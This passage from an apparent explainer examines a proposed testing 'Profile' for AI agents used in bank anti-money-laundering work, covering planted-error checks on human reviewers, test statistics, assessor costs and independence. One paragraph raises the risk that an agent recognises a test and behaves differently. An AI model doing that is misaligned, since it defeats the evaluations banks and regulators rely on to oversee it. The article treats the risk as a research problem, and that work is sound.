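A useful test needs more planted errors than a bank might expect. If an analyst catches 15 out of 20, the catch rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%. If the analyst catches 75 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 65% to 83%. Pooling a team's results would give a useful figure sooner, but it could hide one analyst who approves everything.

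Planted errors can also change the behaviour they measure. If one real recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and the bank plants errors in one in 100, analysts will see errors about eleven times as often as before. They may become more alert. If so, the test would overestimate how well they catch errors without it, but the bank could keep them alert by planting errors permanently.

Such a safeguard could become more important as agents improve. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that as an AI system becomes more reliable, organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it. A reviewer who hasn't seen an error for months has little reason to expect one in the next case.

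Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established which approval times or rejection rates separate careful review from reflexive approval. They also want protections for staff, since managers could use the results to punish individuals. Analysts who feared punishment might reject more proposals just to look careful, which would make the figures less informative.

### Cost, assessors and rare failures

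Renewing the Profile every month could take a lot of expert time for high-risk agents. If an expert needs 15 minutes to check each explanation for invented facts, testing one agent on 300 alerts takes 75 hours, or 900 hours a year with monthly tests. If the agent's model or tools changed every week and each change required a full retest, the total would be 3,900 hours a year, about the workload of two full-time experts.

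Frequent changes also prevent evidence from accumulating, because each one restarts the count of error-free cases. If a bank tested 300 alerts a month and its agent changed materially every month, the bank could never show that the error rate was below about 1%.

Even a long test can miss rare situations. If a type of laundering appears in one alert in 10,000, a random test of 300 alerts has a 3% chance of including it. Testers could deliberately add unusual cases, but only for patterns they already know. Hsu and colleagues accept that some risk will remain between tests and that test environments leave out some of the complexity of real work.

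The agent might also behave differently during a test. The Profile borrows the idea of a defined domain from standards for automated driving, but language models, unlike cars, can often tell when they are being tested, as an article in Open Banker points out. Hsu and colleagues list this among their open questions. A bank could make its tests harder to recognise by mixing marked cases into the agent's normal queue, with any resulting actions blocked.

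Independent assessors don't yet have agreed professional qualifications. Hsu and colleagues leave open who could act as an assessor, what rules would prevent conflicts of interest, and whether a registry should recheck a sample of Profiles. If banks choose and pay their own assessors, an assessor who fails many agents may lose business. The allegations about Delve's auditors are one reason a buyer would want to know who hired the assessor. Having a registry assign assessors would reduce the problem, though someone would still have to fund it.

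Hsu and colleagues argue that MLCommons's non-profit status reduces commercial conflicts of interest. But many of its more than 125 members and partners are technology companies, and some develop the AI that banks would be testing. It would therefore help if people outside MLCommons could inspect the tests and thresholds.

Banks may also hesitate to pay for a Profile without knowing whether supervisors will accept it. MLCommons told the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, that high start-up costs and uncertain recognition by regulators have kept efforts to certify AI small (*Response to the FSB Consultation Report*, 2026). The OCC's framework doesn't require a Profile or any other particular format.

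A named owner has to sign each Profile, which is another practical difficulty. BSI, the British standards body, has found limited evidence that organisations consistently have clear owners for their AI. The signature would add little if the owner couldn't restrict or stop the agent. Large banks may already have some of the other material. JPMorganChase, for example, lists tracing agents' actions, constraining their activity and defining their identity among its governance practices.

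Hsu and colleagues plan to check first whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words. Banks would then compile Level 1 Profiles and test some of the agents, and the developers would stop or change the plan if the results weren't worth the cost. One sign of success would be finding faults that surprise the banks, such as a control that is documented but not in place.

Finding such faults would make the Profile useful even if it couldn't predict which agents will fail. Testing whether it can would require Profiles for many deployments and a record of what later went wrong at each one, including errors that only a random audit would find. Nobody yet knows whether agents with better Profiles cause less harm, and Hsu and colleagues list this as a question for future research.
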